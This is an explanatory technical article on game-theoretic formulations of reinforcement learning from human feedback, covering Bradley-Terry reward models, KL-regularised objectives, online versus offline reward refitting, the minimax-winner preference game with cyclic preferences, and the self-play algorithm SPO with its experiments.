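# Game-theoretic formulations of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the problem of stale data

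## The training loop: policies, rollouts, preferences and rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model using people's judgements of its outputs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well each one went, and shifts towards the actions with higher rewards. RLHF is for tasks where nobody can write a formula for the reward, such as answering a question helpfully or making a simulated robot do a backflip. Instead, people compare pairs of outputs, and a second model, trained on their choices, supplies the reward.

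The method became widely known through OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of post-training, the work that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. The other parts are fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics problems, where a program can check the result.

The parts of an RLHF system affect one another. The model changes in response to the reward during training, and the reward also changes if people keep judging the model's new outputs. Game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do, can be used to describe the whole system and study where it will settle. However, the payoff in a game depends on what the players do now, while training uses outputs and judgements collected earlier, and the players may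 have changed since then.

### One cycle of RLHF

The policy, written π, is the model being trained, and it is a probability distribution over outputs. For a language model, π(y | x) is the probability of the response y to the prompt x. For a robot or a program that plays video games, the policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A rollout is one output sampled from the policy, either a single response or a whole trajectory of situations and actions.

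*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the loop as four repeating phases: collect trajectories, ask for preferences, infer the reward, and optimise the policy. Suppose a language model is asked to summarise a news article. The model is the policy, and because it is a distribution over responses, sampling it twice will usually give two different summaries. A rater picks one, and the pair with this label is a comparison. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked for comparisons rather than scores because people gave them more consistently. To speed up labelling, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, showed each rater between four and nine responses and asked for a ranking, which yields 36 comparisons when there are nine responses.

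Raters often disagree. Those who labelled the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A reward model has to allow for this, and the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x. Then

Pr(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

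where y₁ ≻ y₂ means that the rater prefers y₁, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

The reward model is a neural network that computes r. Its training minimises a loss which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

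Loss(r) = −E log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where E is the average over all comparisons, y_w is the winner of a pair and y_l the loser. The loss is close to zero when the network scores the winner far above the loser, and it grows with the gap when the network has the order wrong. Only differences in score enter the formula, so adding the same amount to every response to a prompt changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues settled the zero point by shifting the scores until human-written answers averaged 0. Christiano and colleagues made a different adjustment. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, since people make slips however lopsided the pair.

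In the last phase the policy changes so that its rollouts score higher. Maximising the score alone would be risky, because the reward model has learned from certain kinds of output and may be badly wrong about others. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began:

maximise over π:  E r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

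Here E averages over responses sampled from π. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the same average applied to log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and large when π puts much of its probability on responses that π_ref rarely gives. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

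This problem has an exact solution. Start by writing the whole objective as one average over responses from π, the average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Now define a new policy

π⋆(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

in which Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1. In terms of π⋆ the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π⋆) − log Z(x). The choice of π has no effect on Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimum is therefore π = π⋆.

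The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. If π_ref gives two responses equal probability and one scores a point higher, the optimal policy picks the better response 73% of the time with β = 1. With β = 0.1, it picks the worse one about once in 22,000 samples. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02, at which a one-point lead would in theory multiply a response's odds by exp(50).

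Calculating Z(x) takes too much computation because it requires a sum over every possible response of a language model, so most RLHF systems move towards π⋆ by many small updates on rollouts, commonly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by solving the formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π⋆/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Their method, direct preference optimisation, fits the policy directly to a fixed set of comparisons, with no separate reward model and no rollouts during training.

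### Refitting the reward model or freezing it

Nothing in these formulas settles how often each phase should run, and two influential systems made opposite choices.

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using people's comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. Three processes ran in parallel. One updated the policy against the current reward model, another sent pairs of clips to a human, and the third refitted the reward model to the comparisons received so far. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy. After that, the labelling rate fell as 2,000,000/(T + 2,000,000), where T is the number of frames so far, halving by frame two million. This schedule balanced getting a decent reward model early against saving some labels for behaviour the policy had yet to discover. In the Atari runs, the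 reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, which gave new ones more weight.

With this arrangement, the reward keeps changing while the policy learns from it. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based training, also warns of this problem. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms because of the changing reward. These algorithms adjust the policy's probabilities directly in the direction of higher reward, and the team expected them to tolerate the changes. They had reason to accept a changing reward, because a test in which they gathered all the comparisons at the start went badly.

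InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that Ouyang and colleagues described five years later, separated the phases. The team fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on demonstrations, collected rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts, and trained a single reward model with 6 billion parameters. The reward model stayed fixed while PPO ran. PPO used 256,000 rollouts in batches of 512, and the trainer split each batch into eight minibatches and passed over them once, which works out to 500 batches and 4,000 policy updates.

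Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's in 85% of cases. This is evidence for the whole recipe, including the demonstrations, and doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the last two steps can repeat indefinitely, using new comparisons of outputs from the best policy so far. In practice, most of their comparisons used outputs from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

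Keeping the phases apart lets engineers fit the reward model with ordinary supervised learning and test it on its own, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. But practice has moved partway back towards refitting. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) reports that leading pipelines now retrain the reward model periodically on outputs of the current policy. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the two arrangements offline RLHF, in which all the comparisons exist before training starts, and online RLHF, in which new ones arrive during training.

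### Three clocks

An RLHF system that refits its reward model runs three processes at different rates. It updates the policy, generates rollouts in rounds that each begin when the generating machines load a fresh copy of the policy, and refits the reward model when a batch of labels comes back from the raters. If every policy update waited for new rollouts and a refit, it would use rollouts from the current policy, scored by a reward model just trained on that policy's outputs. But people label far more slowly than computers update, and few teams would leave expensive machines idle while waiting for labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* even limits its scope to systems in which training does not wait for the human.

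In an example with invented numbers, the trainer updates the policy once a minute, and the generators load the latest policy every ten minutes. Every hour the raters receive a batch of fresh rollouts. They return their labels an hour later, and the refit is immediate. Policy 9 is the policy after nine updates.

| Minute | Policy in training | Policy behind the newest rollouts | Newest comparisons in the reward model |
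|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | from before the run |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | from before the run |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | outputs of policy 0 |
| 119 | 119 | 110 | outputs of policy 0 |
| 120 | 120 | 120 | outputs of policy 60 |

At minute 119, the newest rollouts are nine updates old, but the reward model that scores them was trained on no data more recent than policy 0's. Even just after a refit, its newest comparisons lag by 60 updates. A rollout scored at minute 59 and used for training at minute 61 has a score from a reward model that the refit has since replaced. Data can go stale in several ways, and fixing one may not fix the others. Faster generators, for example, would not make the comparisons any newer.

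Reinforcement learning has two older terms for the age of rollouts. Learning is on-policy when the rollouts come from the policy being updated, as when a language model generates a batch of answers, learns from them once and discards them. It is off-policy when they come from a different policy, as when a robot learns from trials run last week by an earlier version of its controller. PPO and its predecessor TRPO are on-policy methods, while SAC, which learns from a store of past rollouts, is off-policy. The boundary is a little blurred in practice, since by the time InstructGPT trained on the eighth minibatch of each batch, the policy that had generated it was seven updates old.

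"On-policy" and "off-policy" describe only rollouts, and are easily confused with "online" and "offline", which describe comparisons. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning was very nearly on-policy but also offline, because it used fresh rollouts and a reward model trained on old comparison labels.

### The loop as a game

A game is zero-sum when the players' payoffs always add up to zero, as in chess with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each hand at random a third of the time. Liu, Sun and Li (2024), in *Large Language Models as Agents in Two-Player Games*, define the equilibrium in terms of policies, where neither player can raise its expected return by switching to another policy while the other player keeps its own.

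An equilibrium describes where play might come to rest. Regret measures how well a player does on the way there, by comparing a sequence of choices with the best fixed choice in hindsight. If a player chooses p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_T, and the loss function in round t is ℓ_t, then following Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the regret is

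Σ ℓ_t(p_t) − min over p of Σ ℓ_t(p),

with both sums running over the T rounds. Someone who calls 100 coin tosses and gets 50 wrong, when calling heads every time would have got 40 wrong, has a regret of 10. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows. The loss function may differ from round to round, which makes the measure suitable for a player whose opponent is also learning.

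Researchers have formulated RLHF as a game in three ways. In the first, two policies compete for the rater's preference, and each policy's payoff depends on how often its outputs beat the other's. In the second, a policy plays against an adversarial reward model, which is a plausible reward function selected because the policy does badly under it. In the third, the policy moves first, as the leader, and the reward model is then refit to the outputs the policy now produces.

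## Human preferences as a zero-sum game between two policies

In the preference game, two players each submit a policy. Both policies answer the same prompt, and a rater picks the better answer. The first player's payoff is the preference function P(y, y'), which is twice the probability that the rater prefers y to y', minus 1. A response that always wins earns 1, one that always loses earns −1, and one that wins 70% of the time earns 0.4. For whole policies, the payoff is the average over prompts and responses,

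P(π, π') = E P(y, y'),  with y sampled from π(· | x) and y' from π'(· | x).

This definition doesn't use rewards. Humans can't judge every pair that comes up in training, so a preference model usually replaces them. Unlike a reward model, it takes two responses together as input and predicts how often raters would choose the first.

### Why an equilibrium exists

Swapping the two responses flips the sign of the payoff, so P(y', y) = −P(y, y') and a response played against itself earns 0. This antisymmetry makes the game zero-sum and gives neither player an advantage.

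The payoff is also linear in each player's probabilities, and any mixture of two policies is itself a policy. Under these conditions, von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that

max over π, min over π' of P(π, π')  =  min over π', max over π of P(π, π').

Because P is antisymmetric, the second player can force a draw by copying whatever policy the first player commits to, so the left side is at most 0. Likewise, the first player can copy the second, so the right side is at least 0. Since the two sides are equal, both are 0, and some policy π⋆ satisfies P(π⋆, π') ≥ 0 for every policy π'. This policy is the minimax winner, and no other policy beats it more than half the time.

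The minimax winner π⋆ is also optimal for the second player, because the payoff is antisymmetric and so no rival can gain against it. Both players choosing π⋆ is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues prove differently that a symmetric equilibrium exists. If (p, q) is an equilibrium, then (q, p) is also one by antisymmetry. In a zero-sum game, the first player's strategy from one equilibrium and the second player's strategy from another also form an equilibrium, so (p, p) is one too. A single policy can therefore find the equilibrium by training against itself.

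The idea is decades older than RLHF and comes from social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Swamy and colleagues trace it to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. In the social choice version, the players choose lotteries over candidates, and voters take the place of raters. Voting theorists also call the minimax winner a maximal lottery. In 2012, Yue and colleagues studied dueling bandits, in which a program repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one won. In 2015, Dudík and colleagues extended the game to duels whose best option depends on the context, just as the best response in RLHF depends on the prompt.

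Two groups then brought the game to RLHF at about the same time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared in 2023, applied it to language models that summarise text, and Swamy and colleagues applied it to simulated robots.

### A cycle of three responses

The case for the game is clearest when preferences are cyclic. In an example from *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026), users judging an assistant's advice on how to spend a Sunday might, as a group, prefer outdoor activities to reading, reading to television, and television to outdoor activities. No set of scores can represent these preferences, because outdoor activities would have to score both higher and lower than television.

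Swamy and colleagues built a numerical example with three responses, a, b and c. Raters prefer a to b 70% of the time, so P(a, b) = 2/5. They always prefer b to c and c to a, so P(b, c) = P(c, a) = 1.

Suppose a policy gives these responses with probabilities p_a, p_b and p_c. A rival that always answers a earns 2/5 · p_b − p_c against it. Always answering b earns p_c − 2/5 · p_a, and always answering c earns p_a − p_b. For a minimax winner, none of these can be positive. Chaining the three conditions gives

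2/5 · p_b ≤ p_c ≤ 2/5 · p_a ≤ 2/5 · p_b,

and since the chain ends where it began, every term in it must be equal. Hence p_a = p_b and p_c = 2/5 · p_a, and the only such policy is (5/12, 5/12, 1/6). Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Response c gets the least because a and b are the most evenly matched pair.

To show that standard RLHF does not find the minimax winner, Swamy and colleagues simplify the fitted reward to (0, 1, 0). A policy trained on that reward, starting from a uniform reference policy, outputs *a* and *c* equally often whatever the KL penalty, while the minimax winner outputs *a* 2.5 times as often as *c*. They also prove that direct preference optimisation, which relies on the same Bradley-Terry model, has a lower loss at the uniform policy than at the minimax winner.

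The reward that a Bradley-Terry model would actually learn is a little different. Suppose raters compare each pair equally often. Munos and colleagues show that the best-fitting reward must reproduce each response's average win rate against the responses in the data. Adding up the win rates from its two pairings, a has 0.7 + 0 = 0.7, b has 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, and c has 1 + 0 = 1. With scores of −s for a, s for b and 0 for c, all the conditions reduce to

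σ(s) + σ(2s) = 1.3,

which gives s ≈ 0.42. The fitted reward is about (−0.42, 0.42, 0), and it predicts that b beats a about 70% of the time, when in truth a beats b 70% of the time. The fit has the direction of that comparison exactly wrong because b's perfect record against c outweighs its losses to a.

The policy then amplifies the mistake. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives b 98.5% of the time and a about once in 4,000 samples. No positive β would make a and b equally likely, because their scores differ.

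Disagreement between raters could not by itself produce an example this extreme. Every rater prefers b to c and c to a, so the 70% who choose a over b are contradicting themselves. When each rater has a consistent ranking, the three win rates around a cycle can add up to at most 2, because any one ranking satisfies at most two of the three preferences. Here they add up to 2.7. Rates of 55% for a over b, 70% for b over c and 70% for c over a stay within the limit, and the fitted reward still puts b first although a beats it. But the rival that always gives a would then win only 55% of the time against b, instead of 70%, so choosing b would be a much smaller mistake.

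### Adding the KL penalty

Munos and colleagues add the same penalty that standard RLHF uses. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, study this version too. Each player now pays for moving away from the reference policy:

J(π, π') = P(π, π') − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

(Both groups measure the payoff as a win probability between 0 and 1, so β here is twice their coefficient.) The reasons for the penalty are the same as in standard RLHF, and Ye and colleagues add that human labels may be unrepresentative or carelessly chosen.

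Against a fixed opponent, this is an ordinary RLHF problem in which the reward for y is its average preference over the opponent, P(y, π'). The formula for the optimal policy from standard RLHF therefore still applies. At a symmetric equilibrium the opponent is the policy itself, which gives an equation that Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, write out:

π⋆(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(P(y, π⋆)/β) / Z(x).

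The unknown policy appears on both sides, so an algorithm has to approach the solution in steps.

The penalty also makes the equilibrium unique. Without it, if two responses each won half the time against the other, every mixture of them would be an equilibrium. The KL term is strictly convex, so there is exactly one best response to each opponent. If there were two equilibrium policies, both would be best responses to the same opponent, because strategies from different equilibria can be recombined. The two policies would therefore be identical. Munos and colleagues give a more general proof using the theory of monotone games.

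To measure how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium, theorists use the duality gap,

gap(π, π') = max over p of J(p, π') − min over q of J(π, q).

The first term of the gap is the highest payoff any first player could get against π', and the second is the payoff the current first player gets against its strongest opponent. At an equilibrium the two terms are equal, so the gap is zero. Ye and colleagues point out that, because the game is antisymmetric, it is enough to bound one player's losses. If no rival can gain more than ε against a policy, the gap for that policy paired with itself is at most 2ε.

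The table applies this to the three-response example. Every policy starts from a uniform reference, and the last three columns omit the penalty to measure how easily a rival policy could win the raters' preference.

| Policy | a | b | c | Best rival | Rival's win rate | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform reference | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | always b | 60% | 0.40 |
| Trained on the fitted reward, β = 0.1 | 0.02% | 98.5% | 1.5% | always a | 69% | 0.76 |
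| Regularised equilibrium, β = 1 | 29% | 41% | 30% | always b | 59% | 0.37 |
| Regularised equilibrium, β = 0.1 | 38% | 45% | 17% | always b | 51% | 0.05 |
| Minimax winner | 41.7% | 41.7% | 16.7% | none | 50% | 0 |

Training on the fitted reward leaves the policy easier to beat than it was before training. The regularised equilibrium does better, but it approaches the minimax winner only as β shrinks. Liu and colleagues object to regularisation because the regularised equilibrium no longer guarantees a 50% win rate against every rival. It still has a weaker guarantee. Since J(π⋆, π') ≥ 0, a rival's winning margin can't exceed β times the amount by which its KL divergence from the reference policy exceeds the equilibrium's. Whether that is enough depends on how much one trusts the preference model far from the reference policy.

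### When a true reward exists

If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, the response with the highest score beats every other response at least half the time, so always giving it is a minimax winner. Maximising the reward without a penalty leads to the same answer, so choosing the game formulation doesn't make the target any worse in this case.

With a KL penalty, though, the two approaches differ. For two responses whose scores differ by d, reward maximisation multiplies the odds of the better one by exp(d/β), whereas the equilibrium of the game multiplies them by exp(P/β), where P is the preference between the two responses and cannot exceed 1. Increasing the score gap from 3 to 6 doubles the exponent under reward maximisation but raises it by only about 10% in the game, because P rises only from 0.91 to 0.995.

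It is debatable which behaviour is better. The game ignores how much better a response is once raters reliably choose it. But the labels contain little information about large differences in score, since gaps of 3 and 6 points correspond to win rates of 95% and 99.8%. A reward model's estimate of a 6-point gap is therefore mostly extrapolation.

When policies are constrained, the one with the highest average score can also differ from the one most likely to win, even if a Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly. Munos and colleagues consider three responses with scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and allow only policies that give the first exactly twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two in that ratio has the highest average score, 0.73, because the second response scores so high. Always giving the third scores only 0.69, yet it beats the mixture 50.5% of the time.

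Ye and colleagues note that if the game's payoff were the log-odds of winning instead of the probability, it would equal r(y) − r(y') under Bradley-Terry. Each term depends on only one player's response, so the game would split into two separate reward-maximisation problems, each with the standard RLHF solution. They kept the probability, mostly for historical reasons.

The preference payoff can also appear in algorithms not designed as games. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's reasoning models, samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun show that in a group of two, the better response always scores +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference in reward. If there are no ties, the average score under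 π is exactly P(π, π_old), where π_old is the policy that generated the responses. However, GRPO's penalty has a different form, so the algorithm need not settle at the same equilibrium.

### How common are cycles?

Papers that promote the preference game usually cite evidence of intransitive preferences from psychology and economics, especially May (1954) and Tversky (1969). Munos and colleagues treat it as unsettled whether individuals have such preferences, and argue mainly from disagreement within groups. Suppose three people rank responses 1, 2 and 3 from best to worst as 3, 1, 2; 2, 3, 1; and 1, 2, 3. Each person's preferences are consistent, but two of the three people prefer 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1.

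That proves cycles can happen, but not how often they do. Ye and colleagues note that Bradley-Terry reward models reach only about 70% accuracy in practice. This is weak evidence for cycles, because ordinary disagreement among raters would have much the same effect. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. At that rate, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single rater 73% of the time if the disagreement were concentrated in a few pairs, and 84% if it were spread over all of them.

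Ye and colleagues also trained a reward model and a preference model on the same data, starting from the same language model, and tested both on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs. On reasoning, the preference model was more accurate by 6.5 percentage points with Google's Gemma-2B and by 7 points with Meta's LLaMA3-8B. On chat and safety, the two models were within two points of each other. These results favour preference models, but the gain came on mathematics and coding, where raters' preferences seem least likely to be cyclic. The preference model may have done better there because it processes both answers together, which makes errors easier to detect.

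A table that Munos and colleagues published for another purpose allows a more direct check of transitivity. They had PaLM 2, a large language model from Google, compare summaries from 14 policies, including a supervised model, an RLHF model and several trained with the preference game. The results put the policies in an almost perfect order. The only cycles involve four policies whose win rates against each other all lie between 48.8% and 51.2%, so they could easily be sampling noise. The judge was not human, and averaging over many prompts can hide cycles within single prompts. Still, at the level of whole policies, transitivity looks like a good approximation here.

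Theory doesn't settle how often majority preferences form cycles either. If many raters each ranked three responses at random, the majority preferences would form a cycle about 9% of the time, and the chance that no response beats all the others grows with the number of responses. But people share many tastes. If raters differed only in how long they like answers to be, and each preferred lengths closer to their own ideal, the median rater's favourite would beat every other response and no cycle could form.

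There is a case for the game even when preferences contain no cycles. Suppose a beats both b and c 51% of the time, while b always beats c. These preferences are transitive, with a first, b second and c last. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to evenly sampled pairs ranks b first, because b has a higher average win rate, whereas the minimax winner always gives a. The reward model would also have chosen a if nobody had compared anything with c, so its choice between the two better responses depends on whether the data include comparisons with the worst one. Mixed groups of raters are another common problem. Liu and colleagues point out that even if two groups each fit a Bradley-Terry model perfectly, their combined preferences generally do not.

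### Is the equilibrium the right target?

Voting theory gives some support for the minimax winner. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside it. If one response beats all others, it forms the Smith set by itself. In the three-response cycle, the set contains all three. A minimax winner never gives a response from outside the set, a property known as Smith consistency. To see why, suppose a policy sometimes gives outside responses. A rival that copies the policy but leaves those responses out wins half the time on average when the policy answers from inside the set, and more than half the time when it answers from outside. The rival therefore wins more than half the time overall, so the original policy wasn't a minimax winner. A policy trained on a Bradley-Terry reward isn't guaranteed to stay inside the Smith set, as the 51% example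 shows.

The equilibrium is also consistent when datasets are combined. If two groups of raters have the same minimax winner, it is also a minimax winner for the merged group, because its payoff against any rival is an average of its payoffs in the two groups, neither of which is negative. Swamy and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Brandl, Brandt and Seedig that no deterministic choice rule can match minimax winners on all consistency properties of this kind. They consider this consistency useful for anyone who reuses preference data.

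The most contested argument is that the equilibrium reflects diverse tastes. Munos and colleagues describe three types of rater whose preferences combine into a cycle. When the types are equally common, the equilibrium gives each response a third of the time. If one type becomes one percentage point rarer and the other two make up the difference, the probabilities shift by a point or less. By contrast, a tiny change in the proportions moves the reward-based policy from always giving one response to always giving another.

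That stability is attractive, but it comes from the cycle. With only two responses there is no cycle, and if raters prefer one by 51% to 49%, the minimax winner gives that response every time. Swamy and colleagues criticise reward models for satisfying only half the population when two responses are equally popular, but the unregularised game also allows this, since every policy is an equilibrium at exactly 50%. The KL penalty preserves some variety. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the 51% choice appears about 55% of the time.

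Someone who wants raters' views represented might prefer preference matching, in which the policy reproduces the raters' proportions, so that a response chosen by 70% of them appears 70% of the time. This goal conflicts with being unbeatable, since a rival that always gives the majority's choice would beat the 70–30 policy 56% of the time. Tuning the penalty doesn't resolve the conflict, because the β needed for matching depends on how opinion is split. With a uniform reference, the regularised game produces a 70–30 split when β is about 0.47, but matching a 90–10 split requires a β of about 0.36.

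Ordinary reward maximisation can also match the raters' proportions in this two-response case. Under Bradley-Terry, a 70–30 preference means a score difference of log(7/3), so a uniform reference and β = 1 reproduce the proportions exactly. The log-odds version of the game would do the same. Defenders of the equilibrium can reply that matching is a poor goal when the minority is mistaken, for instance when 30% of raters miss an error in a proof. That reply is much weaker for questions of taste.

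A random answer may also not serve the people who disagree. A mixed policy draws every user's answer from the same distribution, so someone who always wants outdoor activities will still sometimes get an answer about television. If the prompt included enough about the user's tastes, the raters relevant to that prompt would agree more and many cycles would disappear. The game allows for this, because both P and the policy can depend on the prompt. Randomising is therefore a sensible compromise mainly when the system can't tell its users apart.

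## Algorithms that solve the preference game by self-play

The minimax winner is easy to calculate for three responses, but a language model has too many possible responses to list. Algorithms therefore approach the minimax winner through many small updates. The classical method trains two policies against each other, each with a no-regret algorithm, and the averages of the two sequences of policies converge to an equilibrium. With neural networks, such adversarial training is often unstable, and two large language models require a lot of memory. Swamy and colleagues proved that the second policy is unnecessary, and their algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), trains one policy against itself.

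### Why one player is enough

Suppose two players have policies p_t and q_t in round t. The first player's loss for choosing a policy σ is −P(σ, q_t), and the second player's is P(p_t, σ). If the two policies happen to be the same, antisymmetry gives

−P(σ, q_t) = P(q_t, σ) = P(p_t, σ),

so both players face the same loss function. Two players who run the same algorithm on the same losses will also choose the same next policy. (If the algorithm uses random numbers, they can share them.) By induction, players who start with the same policy have identical policies in every round, so running one copy of the algorithm gives the same result as running two.

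A short calculation then gives the rate of convergence. The single player's loss function in round t is −P(p, p_t). Its actual loss is always zero, because it faces a copy of itself. Its regret is therefore

Reg(T) = max over p of Σ P(p, p_t) = T · max over p of P(p, p̄),

where p̄ is the average iterate, the equal mixture of all T policies. The second step works because the payoff is linear in the opponent's probabilities. The best rival's margin over p̄ is thus exactly the regret per round. Since the game is symmetric, the duality gap is twice that, 2Reg(T)/T, which shrinks to zero for any no-regret algorithm.

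### A reward that changes with the policy

Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the reward

r_t(y) = P(y, π_t) = E P(y, y'),  with y' sampled from π_t.

The reward for a response is its expected preference over the current policy's rollouts. The policy's average reward against itself is always zero, and a response that receives a high reward early in training may receive a negative one later, after the policy has improved.

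The standard no-regret algorithm here is exponential weights, also known as Hedge:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η r_t(y)).

Here η is the learning rate, and ∝ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. This is the formula for the optimal policy in standard RLHF, with the current policy replacing the reference policy and 1/η replacing β. Each round is therefore a small RLHF problem with a penalty for moving away from the current policy, and the reward changes after each round.

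In the three-response example from the previous section, a beats b 70% of the time, b always beats c, and c always beats a. Against a uniform policy, the rewards for a, b and c are −0.2, 0.2 and 0. One update with η = 1 changes the probabilities from a third each to 27%, 40% and 33%.

For a robot, the outcome depends on a whole trajectory of actions. The theoretical version of SPO runs a separate copy of exponential weights for every possible history and rewards each action with the policy's expected win rate after taking it. With H time steps and |A| actions, Swamy and colleagues bound the duality gap of the average policy after T rounds by 8H√(log|A|/T). For a single choice among three responses, this guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 after about 7,000 rounds.

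SPO converges faster when one policy is clearly best. If one policy beats all the others by at least a margin Δ, and no other pair is further apart than Δ, the bound shrinks roughly as 1/T instead of 1/√T. The bounds assume exact knowledge of r_t, but a version that uses only one comparison per round still converges at about 1/√T. SPO can also freeze the policy while raters label a batch of comparisons, if the batch size grows more slowly than √T.

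### Scoring rollouts against a queue

The practical version of SPO for robots and games estimates the reward by keeping a queue of B recent rollouts, typically between 10 and 100. It begins by filling the queue from the starting policy, then repeats these steps:

1. Sample one rollout from the current policy.
2. Compare it with every rollout in the queue. The average preference is its reward.
3. Divide the reward equally among the rollout's H time steps.
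4. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, such as PPO, TRPO or SAC.
5. Add the new rollout to the queue and discard the oldest.

With B = 10, a rollout that wins seven comparisons and loses three has a reward of 0.4. If it lasted 1,000 steps, each step receives 0.0004.

Dividing the reward equally doesn't change which policies are best, because the shares still add up to the original reward. It can make it harder for the algorithm to predict future rewards, since the same action in the same situation may earn different amounts depending on the rest of the trajectory. But Swamy and colleagues found that in practice it made learning considerably faster.

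This version departs from the theorem in two ways. The rollouts in the queue come from slightly older policies, so the reward only approximates r_t. The algorithm also returns the single policy that did best on validation data, whereas the theorem is about the average of all the policies.

A shared queue also requires every rollout to attempt the same task. Comparing a summary of an election report with a summary of a football match would show little about the quality of either. A separate queue for each prompt would rarely help, because most prompts appear only once or a few times. For language models, SPO therefore samples at least two fresh responses to each prompt and scores each by its average preference over the others. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 comparisons, whereas a reward model would need to compute only eight scores and can also score a single response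 on its own.

### Experiments with SPO

Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a reward model that they kept refitting to comparisons of recent rollouts during training. This is a stronger baseline than InstructGPT's frozen reward model, and freezing the reward model partway through training made the baseline worse. Both methods used the same reinforcement learning algorithms and networks, so only the source of the reward differed.

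The first test was a choice among three options with cyclic preferences, for which the exact minimax winner is known. Over runs of 50 million steps, SPO's average choices matched it almost exactly for several preference cycles. The reward-model baseline ended up almost always choosing a single option. Training became unstable when the team refitted the reward model more often than once every 16 policy updates. More frequent refitting might in principle have helped, because a reward model fitted to the current policy's rollouts begins to resemble SPO's reward.

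The second cyclic test used Ant-v3, a simulated four-legged robot that walks on a flat plane. The preference between two trajectories depended mostly on the directions in which they ended. A trajectory lost to any other that ended in the 45-degree slice in front of it. The preference also gave a smaller weight to distance from the starting point, up to a radius of 10. By symmetry, the minimax winner should finish in every direction equally often. During training, the robot's finishing points swept out full circles with a radius of about 10. Swamy and colleagues saw the same pattern in all ten runs.

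The remaining tests used simulated control tasks with a known reward function. When the preferred trajectory was always the one with the higher true reward, SPO matched the baseline or learned in fewer steps. This is a little surprising, because a reward model can represent such preferences perfectly and can identify which individual steps were good.

SPO did worse when some comparison labels were flipped at random, keeping up with the baseline on some tasks but falling noticeably behind on others. A reward model averages out errors by fitting many labels at once, whereas SPO passes the errors straight to the policy. The team suggests that refitting a preference model during training might close the gap.

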